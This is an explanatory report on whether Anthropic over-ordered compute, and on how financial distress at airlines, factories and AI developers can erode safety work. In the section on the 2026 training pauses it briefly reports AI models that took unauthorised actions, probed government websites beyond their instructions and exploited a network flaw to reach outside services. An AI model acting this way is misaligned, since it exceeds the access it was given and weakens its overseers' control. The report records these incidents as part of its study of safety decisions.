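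Patel objected that this caution did not fit Amodei's other forecasts. Amodei expected AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years, and Patel said he would buy $5 trillion of compute to run one. Amodei replied that he could not be sure of the year, and that a company that had ordered compute for mid-2027 would go bankrupt if such an AI arrived in mid-2028 instead. He added that even a brilliant AI would take time to earn money, since a new drug would still need trials, factories and approval.

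He also argued that a surprisingly profitable year suggests a developer ordered too little compute. A developer splits its compute between serving customers, which earns money now, and training new models. In his simplified example, a developer spends $100 billion a year on compute, uses half of it to serve customers who pay $150 billion, and makes a profit of $50 billion. If demand is higher than expected, the developer moves compute from research to customers and profit rises. If demand is lower, the spare compute goes to research and the developer can make a loss.

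### The standard ordering rule, and when it fails

Operations managers have a rule for this kind of decision, often called the newsvendor rule after a seller who must buy the day's newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. If a firm loses *u* for each unit it is short and *o* for each unit left over, it should keep buying until the chance that its capacity will meet demand reaches *u* / (*u* + *o*). Up to that point, each additional unit raises the average profit.

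In Amodei's simplified figures, each $1 of compute that serves customers brings in $3 of revenue. Each missing unit therefore costs $2 in lost profit and each spare unit costs $1, so the target probability of meeting demand is 2 / (2 + 1), or 67%. If demand is equally likely to be 20, 40, 60, 100 or 200 units, buying 60 meets it in three cases out of five, which is below the target. Buying 100 meets it in four out of five, so the rule gives 100.

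| Demand | Profit if the firm buys 60 | If it buys 100 | If it buys 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | −40 | −140 |
| 40 | 60 | 20 | −80 |
| 60 | 120 | 80 | −20 |
| 100 | 120 | 200 | 100 |
| 200 | 120 | 200 | 400 |
| Average | 84 | 92 | 52 |

Buying 100 gives the highest average profit but loses 40 in the worst case. If the firm has only 30 in the bank, it has a one in five chance of going bankrupt. The rule doesn't account for this because it averages gains and losses as though the firm could always try again. A newspaper seller can, since they lose only the price of a few unsold papers on a bad day. A firm that ran a one in five risk of ruin every year would have about a one in three chance of lasting five years. Buying 60 lowers the average profit by about 9% but cannot bankrupt the firm.

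High margins make the rule more dangerous. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic booked $16.3 billion of revenue and spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers, according to Kahn, so each dollar of that spending brought in nearly seven. At that ratio the target rises to 85%, and in the example the rule recommends buying 200. If demand then turned out to be 20, the firm would lose 64. (Anthropic also needs compute for research, so its real margins are much thinner.)

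A firm that could go bankrupt should also not buy more than it could pay for in a bad year. That limit depends on its cash and on how easily it can leave its contracts. With 40 in the bank, the firm in the example could buy 100 and survive the worst case. A developer that raises money or negotiates a way out of its contracts can therefore order more without becoming more likely to fail.

### Revenue in 2026

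Anthropic's run rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025, but its booked revenue for that year was nearly $4.6 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). Both figures can be right, because sales grew so fast that December's were far above the monthly average. When Amodei told Patel that revenue had gone from $1 billion to $9 or $10 billion in 2025, he was giving run rates.

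The table uses booked revenue from *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) and, for the third quarter, from Sean. The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second quarter.

| 2026 | Booked revenue ($ billion) | Same, scaled up to a year ($ billion) | Compute and infrastructure cost ($ billion) | Revenue per $1 of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 4.7 | 19 | 3.3 | $1.40 |
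| April–June | 11.6 | 46 | 5.6 | $2.10 |
| July–September | 17.0 | 68 | 9.9 | $1.70 |

In February Amodei guessed that growth would slow somewhat during 2026, but at first it sped up. The run rate reached $47 billion in late May, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). Tenfold yearly growth from $9 billion would have produced only about $23 billion by then. Futurum Group warns that Anthropic reports some sales gross, which makes its figures look larger than those of rivals that report net. But the run rate was in line with Anthropic's own booked revenue, which came to an annualized $46 billion in the second quarter.

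Anthropic probably earned far more revenue than it had expected when it ordered its compute, though there is little direct evidence of its plans. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* cites a reported revenue projection of $10.9 billion for the second quarter, which Anthropic beat by only 6%. But that seems to have been a short-range forecast, and Anthropic buys compute 12 to 18 months before it can use it. It probably ordered much of the capacity it used in mid-2026 in the first half of 2025, when its revenue for the six months was $1.2 billion. Global Data Center Hub reports that Anthropic told investors that customer demand had consistently exceeded its compute and that it had underestimated its needs in the past.

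Revenue growth then slowed to 47% in the third quarter, after revenue more than doubled in the second. At that quarterly rate, revenue would grow about 4.7-fold in a year, slightly less than the fivefold growth that Amodei had used as an example of a ruinous disappointment. Mowshowitz blames the slowdown on models that some users disliked and stronger competition from OpenAI, and thinks growth has probably picked up since. Compute costs rose 77% in the third quarter, faster than revenue.

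### What Anthropic signed

Anthropic signed most of its contracts after Amodei's interview with Patel. At the end of 2025 it had $54.6 billion of fixed or minimum purchase commitments, and about $50.2 billion of leases that had not started. By the end of June 2026 the purchase commitments had reached about $265.6 billion and the leases $321.4 billion. It then added about $245 billion of minimum obligations. Global Data Center Hub warns that these measures overlap, which is one reason the published totals differ.

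KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reported that a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus showed at least $518 billion of spending with six partners over a decade. About 80% of that was non-cancellable, according to both KSL and 程 (2026), in *Anthropic招股书，全招了*. The public version in October listed $630 billion in seven contracts, 70% of it non-cancellable. The non-cancellable amount had risen from about $414 billion to $441 billion, even though its share had fallen.

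The four main cloud suppliers offer very different ways out:

| Supplier | Amount ($ billion) | Ends | Anthropic's way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least 121.3 | July 2033 | Must pay the difference if it spends less |
| Amazon | At least 110.0 | April 2036 | Must pay the difference if it spends less |
| Microsoft | At least 44.9 | June 2033 | Can cancel capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
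| SpaceX | Up to 120.5 | 2029 | 90 days' notice after an initial period |

Anthropic signed the Microsoft contract in November 2025, a month before Amodei's first warning, and the Google and Amazon contracts in March and April 2026. In May, the SpaceX agreement was worth nearly $45 billion, at $1.25 billion a month for three years, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By October Anthropic had almost tripled that agreement, which was its fastest-growing cloud deal and the easiest to leave.

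Anthropic will also lease equipment for the data centres it plans to run for itself. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. Anthropic expects to need another $125 billion to $150 billion of Google's chips between 2028 and 2031, and it does not count that amount in its obligations.

Anthropic's longest commitments are for electricity. Some run for 20 years, with payments that rise every year and no cap on fuel costs. The equipment leases last five years, so the power contracts will outlast several generations of chips.

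Other terms give Anthropic more room than the totals suggest. It tries to reserve buildings early and put off the larger spending on chips. Chips and other equipment make up around 80% of a data centre's cost, according to Tully, so a developer that has reserved only the building can still avoid most of the cost. Suppliers also carry some of the risk. Forlini lists potential financing of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. According to Epoch AI, Google and Broadcom have each agreed to a backstop, which makes the debt behind these deals cheaper. Lucent also helped its customers get credit they could not have obtained alone, and it lost billions when they failed.

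### What customers have promised in return

At the end of June, Anthropic's customers had signed for about $10.8 billion of services that it had not yet delivered, less than it booked in the second quarter alone. Its own purchase commitments were about 25 times as large. About 80% of its revenue in the first half came from business customers who pay by usage. These customers may well be steadier than consumers, as Amodei told Patel, but few of their contracts oblige them to stay.

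Two unnamed customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, or about $550 million. 程 reports that investors guess these were the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot, which also offer rival developers' models and could steer users to those instead. Anthropic has probably become less dependent on them since, as it now has 11,900 business customers that spend more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025.

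Even if customers stay, competition could force Anthropic to cut its prices, which would reduce its revenue per dollar of compute. Anthropic describes this risk to investors.

### Paper losses, cash and the share sale

Anthropic reported a loss of $80 billion for the first half of 2026, but most of it was not a cash loss. The company had raised money with convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss. Mowshowitz writes that the notes have, in effect, already converted.

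Without that charge and a few others, including pay in shares, Anthropic made an operating profit of $1.62 billion. Its operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash, and it had about $3.45 billion left after spending on property and equipment. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reports an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025. By Amodei's reasoning, such a sudden improvement suggests Anthropic had ordered too little compute for 2026.

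At the end of September Anthropic had $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments, and $69.8 billion of its commitments fell due in the following 12 months. On 17 November its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026) proposed an initial public offering of 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. A day later the company set the price at $83 and increased the offering to 980 million shares (Anthropic, 2026). It sold 956 million of those itself, for about $79 billion before fees. The price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026).

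Anthropic therefore gave up about 5% of the company to raise enough money to cover more than a year of its commitments, an option that Marconi also had in 2000 but did not take.

### How much Anthropic now has to grow

Anthropic must pay about $826 billion of the $895.4 billion after September 2027. The payments will be uneven because some contracts end in 2029 and others run for two decades. Spread evenly over seven years, they would come to $118 billion a year, compared with revenue of $68 billion a year at the third-quarter pace.

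Anthropic's non-compute costs, excluding stock-based pay, were about 35% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. If that share holds and the commitments are its whole compute bill, Anthropic would need about $180 billion in annual revenue to cover both, 2.7 times its third-quarter pace. If the payments were spread over five years instead of seven, it would need about $250 billion a year.

If revenue stayed at $68 billion, Anthropic would use up about $26 billion in cash in the year to September 2027 and about $74 billion in each later year. With the money from the share sale, its cash would last until early 2030. It could make the cash last longer by leaving the SpaceX agreements, if the total includes them.

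This is much safer than the position of the buyer in Amodei's example, who fails if revenue grows fivefold a year instead of tenfold. Anthropic could cover its bills if revenue rose 2.7 times over two or three years, and could survive about three years without growth. But falling revenue or more commitments would shorten that time.

### Caution abandoned, or a forecast updated?

The best evidence that Anthropic updated its forecast is that its orders grew in step with its sales in the first half of 2026. Its purchase commitments were about six times its run rate both at the end of 2025 and in mid-2026, and its unstarted leases grew only a little faster. Amodei had argued against ordering as if tenfold growth were certain to continue, not against large orders in general. The $895.4 billion is less than a fifth of the $5 trillion in his example, and at $118 billion a year, it also fits his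 plan to support hundreds of billions of dollars of revenue.

Anthropic also had a better reason than Cisco to believe its shortage reflected real demand. Cisco counted orders that customers later cancelled. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay for what they use, so they cannot inflate it with double orders. Some of them may be experimenting with AI, though, and will stop if it isn't worth the money.

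The evidence that Anthropic became less cautious comes mainly from the second half of the year. It added about $245 billion of obligations after June, when its growth had already begun to slow. These obligations followed a long shortage, and a firm that has just been turning customers away can easily order too much in response. Anthropic told investors, "We expect our revenue growth rate to decline over time", and said it must grow rapidly to pay for its commitments.

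Fast growth also raised Anthropic's forecast without making it much more certain. If revenue grows 50% a year from $68 billion, it reaches $153 billion in two years, less than the roughly $180 billion Anthropic would need. If it keeps growing at the third-quarter pace, it reaches about $1.5 trillion in the same period. The cone of uncertainty is almost as wide as it was in February, and the sums at stake are much larger.

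Anthropic's orders up to the middle of 2026 look like a reasonable response to its sales. Its later orders are harder to justify by revenue alone and depend more on the cash it has raised. That cash could cover a few bad years, but it would cover only a small part of power contracts that last until the 2040s.

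## What financial pressure does to safety in airlines and manufacturing

An AI developer that ran short of money would have to reduce spending, and safety work might be among the first things it cut. The best evidence on whether firms become less safe under financial pressure comes from airlines and factories, where governments have counted accidents and injuries for decades. Most studies find that firms become less safe when profits fall or debts rise, though the effects are usually modest and a few studies find the opposite.

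### Why a firm in debt might refuse to pay for safety

A firm is in **financial distress** when it struggles to meet its payments, whether or not it goes bankrupt. A distressed firm may turn down safety spending that a healthy firm with the same information would approve.

Suppose an airline will be worth 100 next year if it has no accident and 30 if it has one, and the chance of an accident is 20%. Maintenance costing 10 would remove the risk and save 14 on average (20% of the 70 lost in an accident), so it is worth doing. The table shows what happens if the owners have to pay for it.

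| | Airline with no debt | Airline that owes 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Owners' average share without maintenance | 86 | 8 |
| Owners' share with maintenance | 100 | 10 |
| Owners' gain | 14 | 2 |
| Lenders' gain | 0 | 12 |
| Cost to the owners | 10 | 10 |

The owners of the indebted airline would have to spend 10 on maintenance to gain 2, because most of the benefit goes to the lenders. Economists call this **debt overhang**. The lenders could pay for the maintenance and still come out 2 ahead, but they would have to know about the risk and agree to share the cost. That is difficult when a firm owes money to thousands of bondholders.

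Debt can also make owners want more risk. Suppose the airline that owes 90 could expand very fast, with an even chance of being worth 130 or 40 next year. Its average value would be 85, less than the 100 it would be worth if it didn't expand and had no accident. But the owners' average share would rise from 10 to 20, while the lenders' would fall from 90 to 65. This is called **risk shifting**, because the owners keep the gains while the lenders bear most of the losses.

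A firm can also skip maintenance and rely on the reputation it already has. This saves money at once, while customers may take years to notice, and a firm that might fail within the year has less reason to care what they will think. Or it may skip maintenance because it has no cash and cannot borrow.

Some economists expect financial pressure to improve safety. Debt may force managers to run a firm more efficiently, which could also make it safer, and a financially weak firm has good reason to avoid an accident that would bankrupt it.

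### Airline profits and accidents

The classic study, Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Rose compared each airline's accident rate with its operating margin (profit before interest and tax, as a share of revenue) in the previous year. She adjusted for flight length, experience, foreign routes, flying in Alaska and the general improvement in safety over time.

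Airlines whose margins were 7.6 percentage points higher had 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, this meant 3.17 accidents per million flights instead of 3.42. For an airline with 100,000 flights a year, that is one fewer accident every 40 years.

Such a small difference is hard to detect, and Rose's basic estimate narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance. The estimate became larger and more precise when she compared each airline with its own record in other years. This makes it less likely that the result comes from some airlines having managers who are good at both profits and safety.

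The link was strongest among small airlines (fewer than 75,000 flights a year), where the same difference in margin went with 16% to 21% fewer accidents. Rose found no clear effect among the six largest airlines, though there were too few accidents to be sure that small and large airlines differed. She suggests that regulators may watch the largest airlines more closely, or that these airlines can raise money more easily.

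Rose also studied incidents, which are hazardous events that cause no serious harm, at 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986. At small airlines, each additional percentage point of profit margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer incidents. At large airlines, higher profits were associated with more reported incidents. Airlines report many incidents themselves, so an airline that reports carefully may appear less safe than one that doesn't.

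Several earlier studies had found little connection between airlines' finances and their accidents. Rose blames their small samples, and her own results became inconclusive when she split her data into shorter periods.

A later study by Madsen, a researcher at Brigham Young University, is harder to reconcile with hers. It covered 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when their profits were far above or far below their target, according to BYU. Every 10% deviation from the target, in either direction, went with a 7% lower chance of an accident. If that is right, the most dangerous airline is one that is close to its target and trying to reach it. Madsen doubts that managers consciously cut safety spending to reach their targets.

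The two studies cover different periods. Rose measured financial health by an airline's profitability, while Madsen compared its profits with those of its recent past. Airlines in deep financial trouble may also have drawn more attention from inspectors in Madsen's period, though this is only a guess.

### Debt and workplace injuries

Workplace injuries are far more common than plane crashes, so researchers can measure changes in them more precisely. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) matched injury records from about 25,000 American workplaces with the financial accounts of the 2,251 firms that owned them, for 2002 to 2009.

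When a firm's debt rose by 22 percentage points of its assets, a fairly typical difference between firms, its injuries were 5.6% higher the following year, and injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day were 6.5% higher. These effects are larger than earlier estimates of how much injuries change after inspectors fine a company. Injuries were correlated with past debt but not future debt, so the cost of injuries probably did not cause the borrowing.

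Firms with more cash also had fewer injuries, but this pattern disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time. So they studied three events that gave some firms more or less cash for reasons unrelated to safety. The table shows how much injuries fell for a typical (one standard deviation) increase in cash flow.

| Event | Who was affected | Fall in injuries | Main weakness |
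|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 tax holiday | Firms that could bring foreign profits home cheaply | 8.7% | Weaker in one check that compared workplaces in the same industry |
| 2007–08 financial crisis | Firms with a lot of debt to refinance, which lost cash | 11.9% | Affected workplaces already differed from the others, including in their injury trends |
| Oil price changes, 2002–09 | Non-oil workplaces owned by oil producers | 8.4% | Only 150 workplaces, owned by 19 firms |

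None of the three events is conclusive evidence, and Cohn and Wardlaw had to estimate how much cash each one provided. But the events affected different firms, and injuries moved in the expected direction each time, so a hidden cause would have to produce the same result in all three by coincidence.

Safety spending is easy to cut because much of it is staff time. Firms pay people to attend training, sit on safety committees and keep faulty machines switched off until someone repairs them. Most firms don't track what this costs, and the benefit, fewer accidents, comes slowly. Wardlaw told The Safety Mag that firms short of cash often end up "servicing the debt at the expense of softer claims". Research also takes a long time to produce benefits, which may help explain Lucent's retreat from basic research at Bell Labs.

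Cutting safety doesn't seem to save firms money in the long run. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each extra injury lowers a firm's value by about $99,000, though bad management may cause both the injuries and the lower values.

Firms can cut safety even when they are not in financial distress. BP was making large profits in 2005 when an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. American investigators partly blamed a decision to save money by not replacing a worn valve. Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel found that firms that only just met analysts' profit forecasts had more injuries than firms that beat them comfortably or missed them, according to The Pump Handle, a public health blog. This resembles Madsen's result for airlines and suggests that a profit target can do some of the same damage as debt.

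Randall Filer and Devra Golbe, however, found in 2003 that firms with more debt had fewer violations of workplace safety rules. Cohn and Wardlaw answer that the sample was small, that the study did not compare each firm with itself over time, and that a firm can cut training without breaking any rule an inspector would notice. These objections are reasonable, but they do not show that the finding was wrong.

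*Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that workers suffered more injuries and illnesses after their firms broke loan covenants, which are conditions such as a limit on total debt. Breaking a covenant gives lenders more say in how a firm is run, and the study attributes the increase to their pressure to cut costs. One might expect lenders to improve safety, since they gain most from maintenance in the airline example, but they can see costs in the accounts and probably cannot see the risk of an accident.

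### Debt and product recalls

Customers also seem to be at greater risk when a firm is in debt. In *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017) found that firms with more debt, or a higher risk of distress, were more likely to recall a product, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe. Like Cohn and Wardlaw, they looked at firms with a lot of debt falling due when the financial crisis began, and these firms had more recalls.

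*Product Recalls, Resource Reallocation, and Contagion along the Supply Chain* (2013), an early draft, estimates the size of the effect using 816 recalls of cars, food, drugs, medical devices and consumer goods between 2006 and 2010. In an average year, 6.7% of the firms had a recall. Going from the 10th to the 90th percentile of debt raised the probability of a recall by 1.3 percentage points, or about a fifth of the average. A similar increase in research spending lowered it by the same amount.

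Recalls are an imperfect measure of safety, because a firm that recalls a defective product is behaving better than one that finds a defect and keeps quiet. If firms short of money tend to delay recalls, these figures understate the effect of debt.

### Distress compared with bankruptcy

Bankruptcy may relieve some of the pressure that financial distress creates. Phillips and Sertsios (2013), in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?*, studied lost baggage and late flights at U.S. airlines. Quality fell when airlines were in distress, but bankruptcy affected it differently. Lost bags and delays are not safety failures, but preventing them, like preventing accidents, requires airlines to spend money now.

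The two might differ because of debt overhang. An American company that files to reorganise can stop paying most of its old debts while it negotiates with creditors, and it usually comes out owing less. Suppose the airline in the example cuts its debt from 90 to 30. Its owners, who by then are often its former lenders, would receive 70 if there is no accident and nothing if there is one. Maintenance now raises their average share from 56 to 70, and because they receive the full gain of 14, they pay the 10 that maintenance costs.

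By the same reasoning, the worst time for safety may be the months or years before bankruptcy, when the firm still owes all its debts and is trying to avoid filing. A study of airlines by Georges Dionne and colleagues fits this account. According to Cohn and Wardlaw, it found some evidence that debt affected accidents, but only at airlines that owed more than their assets were worth.

### How regulators watch airlines in trouble

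The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airline safety in the United States, inspects airlines more closely when they are in financial trouble. It also supervises them more closely during labour unrest or rapid growth. Edwards (2002) reported in *FAA Increases Safety Vigilance for United, U.S. Airways* that the agency would check whether the two bankrupt airlines were cutting back on maintenance. US Airways' head of safety met FAA officials the day after the airline filed for bankruptcy, according to Fox News' *FAA challenges increase with airline bankruptcies*.

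The FAA has said that extra inspections are routine once a passenger airline enters bankruptcy, according to AviationPros' *Bankruptcy means closer scrutiny for Pinnacle*. But if safety suffers most before bankruptcy, these inspections start late.

Under FAA guidance, safety inspectors should look for early signs of financial trouble at an airline, such as staff turnover and management changes, according to *Oversight of Air Carriers Experiencing Financial Difficulty* (Groff, 2008), a report for the National Transportation Safety Board. The guidance treats unpaid bills and bankruptcy as late signs. Inspectors can also see a commercial credit score for each airline.

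A new airline must also show the Department of Transportation that it has enough money to cover its costs before it starts flying and a quarter of its first year's operating expenses. The department can later restrict or withdraw the airline's permission to operate, but it has no inspectors of its own and relies on the FAA, banks and airlines for information.

Groff wrote the report after a seaplane operated by Chalk's Ocean Airways lost a wing near Miami in December 2005, killing all 20 people on board. Chalk's had failed to find and properly repair cracks in the wing. Before the crash, a department analyst had learned that Chalk's kept cancelling flights for maintenance and was moving passengers to an airline without the right permission. After hearing back from the FAA's inspector about Chalk's safety record, and because Chalk's might soon be sold, the analyst put off a decision and told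 the airline to report future cancellations. The safety board concluded that the FAA had also failed to detect and correct the airline's poor maintenance.

In 1998, two years after a fatal fire on a ValuJet flight, the FAA introduced a better inspection system. Instead of carrying out a set number of inspections, its staff would look for trends in each airline's operations, maintenance and workforce, and concentrate on the greatest risks. This took more inspectors per airline, so the FAA began with ten large, long-established airlines and used a simpler version for the rest. The large airlines carried the most passengers, but Rose had found in 1990 that low profits were linked to more accidents mainly at the smaller ones.

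## What financial distress could do to safety at an AI developer

No leading AI developer has run out of money yet, so there is no direct evidence of how one would treat safety if it did. A developer in distress might cut its safety work, release models too early or refuse to pause training. It might fall under the control of lenders, sell its models to pay its debts, or ask the government for a rescue. Commercial pressure already affects some of these decisions at companies with plenty of cash. Any further effect of distress is conjecture, and the best guide to it is how airlines, factories and telecom companies behaved when they were in financial trouble.

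### Cuts to safety staff and computing time

Safety work at an AI developer takes compute as well as people. OpenAI runs automated systems that monitor its most capable models for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the overhead as roughly 20% of the compute being monitored. At that rate, a developer that spends $5 billion a year on the monitored compute needs another $1 billion to monitor it. Monitoring brings in no revenue, and customers might not notice for a long time if it got worse.

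Safety researchers have run short of compute even at a company that could raise money easily. Jan Leike, who led an OpenAI team researching how to control very capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, the two main independent developers, moved resources towards safety. Anthropic transferred about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams and temporarily stopped work on new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). By the end of November it was moving more than 100 other staff to safety work, according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026). OpenAI rebuilt its research systems after a security incident and gave safety work priority in moving to the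 new ones. No leading developer is known to have cut safety work because it was short of money. But both companies had raised more than $120 billion, and they could move the staff back just as quickly.

A developer short of money might still have plenty of compute. If it had ordered too much under non-cancellable contracts, it would be paying for idle machines, and running safety experiments on them would add little cost. Amodei expects spare compute to go to research when demand is lower than expected. The developer would try to rent out the spare machines first, but in a general slump it might find few customers. Its safety staff would be more at risk of cuts than its compute, because salaries are one of the few large costs it could still reduce.

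### Earlier release of models

A finished model earns nothing until customers can use it, so a developer close to running out of cash has a strong reason to shorten its safety tests. Madsen found that airlines had more accidents when their profits were close to target, which suggests that a developer might also shorten tests to meet a quarterly target, well before it was in distress. Lucent's sales staff behaved similarly at the end of each quarter.

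Anthropic has given up revenue by holding models back. In April 2026 it declined to release a model called Mythos to the public because it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities. In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei told Bloomberg's Emily Chang that withholding it had hurt the company commercially. He also said that cutting off access to its models in China had cost several hundred million dollars, a significant part of Anthropic's revenue at the time.

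The decision on China is the better evidence that a developer may put principle ahead of sales when money is tighter, because Anthropic was much smaller then. But it was growing fast, investors were eager to fund it, and it had no lenders who could close it down for missing a payment. A developer that released a dangerous model might also lose the business customers who provide most of its revenue. That risk matters much less to a company that may fail within months than to one that expects to be selling to those customers in five years.

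### What a 90-day pause would cost

A developer that finds dangerous behaviour in a model may need to stop training until it understands the cause. Fixed contracts make such a pause look expensive. The $518 billion of contracts in Anthropic's draft prospectus would cost $51.8 billion a year if spread evenly over ten years. About 80% of that is non-cancellable, so Anthropic would owe $41.4 billion a year whatever it did, or about $10.2 billion over a 90-day pause.

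This figure overstates the cost of a pause. Anthropic would owe the $10.2 billion whether it paused or not, so it would lose only the work the machines would have done. Many of the machines would keep running, because a developer that pauses training can still sell the models it already has.

About three-quarters of Anthropic's compute seems to have gone to research in the first half of 2026, which gives a rough idea of how much a training pause could affect. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, out of a total compute and infrastructure bill of $8.9 billion. Kahn puts its research computing at $9.7 billion, but that is more than the whole bill, so the figure probably includes other costs.

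| What stops for 90 days | Payments for idle machines ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Everything, including service to customers | 10.2 |
| All research | 7.7 |
| Half of research | 3.8 |
| Half of research, but half of those machines find other work | 1.9 |

Anthropic has been short of compute, so it could probably use many of the machines for other work, such as serving customers it would otherwise turn away, though there would be less such work in a slump.

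The estimate is too low in one respect, because Anthropic has signed many more contracts since that draft. It has $69.8 billion of commitments due in the year to September 2027, or about $17 billion every 90 days, though it can cancel some of them. Anthropic has roughly $210 billion, including the money from its share sale, so it could afford the idle machines.

Delaying a new model may cost more than leaving machines idle. Suppose the new model would raise Anthropic's revenue, $17 billion in the third quarter, by a fifth. A 90-day delay would then lose $3.4 billion in sales, most of it profit, because serving customers costs only about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. If a rival released a better model in the meantime and a tenth of Anthropic's customers left for a year, Anthropic would lose another $6.8 billion in sales.

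These losses would hurt a developer with little cash much more. Debt overhang also gives its owners less reason to accept them, as it did for the indebted airline's owners. An AI accident could harm many people with no stake in the company, so even a healthy developer's owners would bear only part of the damage, and the owners of one about to fail would bear almost none because their stake is already worth little.

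### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in 2026, which shows what developers will do when they can afford it.

In July, after a cyberattack on the AI start-up Hugging Face that involved OpenAI's AI, OpenAI stopped research in which its frontier models could run code or reach the internet. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its newest models for two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

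OpenAI paused training again in September after its agents searched federal government websites in ways that went beyond their instructions, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). Experimental models had also exploited a network flaw to reach outside services. Training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again.

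Anthropic argued in August that its guardrails prevented behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some training environments after its Claude models took unauthorised actions.

| Decision | Length or extent | Cost the company described |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer: pause in reinforcement learning | Two weeks, with the largest run still on hold | Great cost and delays |
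| OpenAI, September: pause in training its latest models | 11 days | None given |
| Anthropic, April: Mythos kept from the public | Selected users only | Lost business, amount not given |
| Anthropic, summer: pause in some training environments | Not given | Product teams stopped new features |
| Anthropic, November: delay to its next model | At least six weeks | "Very substantial" in a close race |
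| Anthropic, November: wait before a new model helps to build the next | 14 days | None given |

OpenAI's pauses are evidence that losses alone don't stop a developer from acting on safety concerns. But OpenAI had just raised a great deal of money, and it paused after public incidents, when carrying on as before would have harmed the company.

Anthropic's November delay is a cleaner test, because no incident forced it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted more time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its systems for detecting misuse improve, according to Parekh, who notes that Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments. The delay came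 less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. Because the company had just raised enough money to afford being careful, we can't tell from this delay what it would do without the money.

Amodei's proposed law would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. This would disrupt a developer much less than a full 90-day pause. Under Anthropic's own 14-day version, the new model can still do safety and security work and other research can continue with older models, so the developer mainly loses speed. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 as a sign of pressure from investors. Amodei responds that even a short wait stops a new model from starting on its successor at once, and that Anthropic may lengthen it. A company that waited 90 days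 alone could lose its lead, and a company in financial distress would have the most to lose by doing so. A law would also hold back its American rivals.

### New owners and lenders

Lenders gain power over a company as its finances get worse. Lucent's lenders set a minimum level of earnings for the company in 2001, and Marconi's creditors took 99.5% of its shares. Workers at American firms suffered more injuries after their employers broke loan conditions.

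A failing AI developer's largest creditors would probably be its compute suppliers, because it would owe them for capacity it could not use. Anthropic's suppliers include its competitors Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Suppliers could forgive some payments in return for shares, a say in the developer's plans or early access to its models. It is hard to guess whether they would use that power to weaken safety work. They would want the business to make money quickly, but they would also suffer if one of its models caused a disaster while running on their computers.

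So far, Anthropic's suppliers do not seem to control what it says. Amodei told Chang that some of them surely wished Anthropic would stop arguing for limits on chip sales to China, but that it had repeated the argument after signing more deals with them. He said the suppliers benefit from those deals as much as Anthropic does, but that would no longer be true if Anthropic couldn't pay.

### Sale of model weights

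A trained model consists of its **weights**, the billions of numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model and retrain it to remove its safeguards. The weights would be among a bankrupt developer's most valuable assets. A US bankruptcy court can approve the sale of a company's assets, and it mostly considers whether creditors are getting a fair price.

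No leading AI developer's model weights have been sold in bankruptcy, but other sensitive assets have. The genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025 and sold its business, including its customers' genetic data, to a non-profit led by its co-founder. Many states had objected to the sale of the data.

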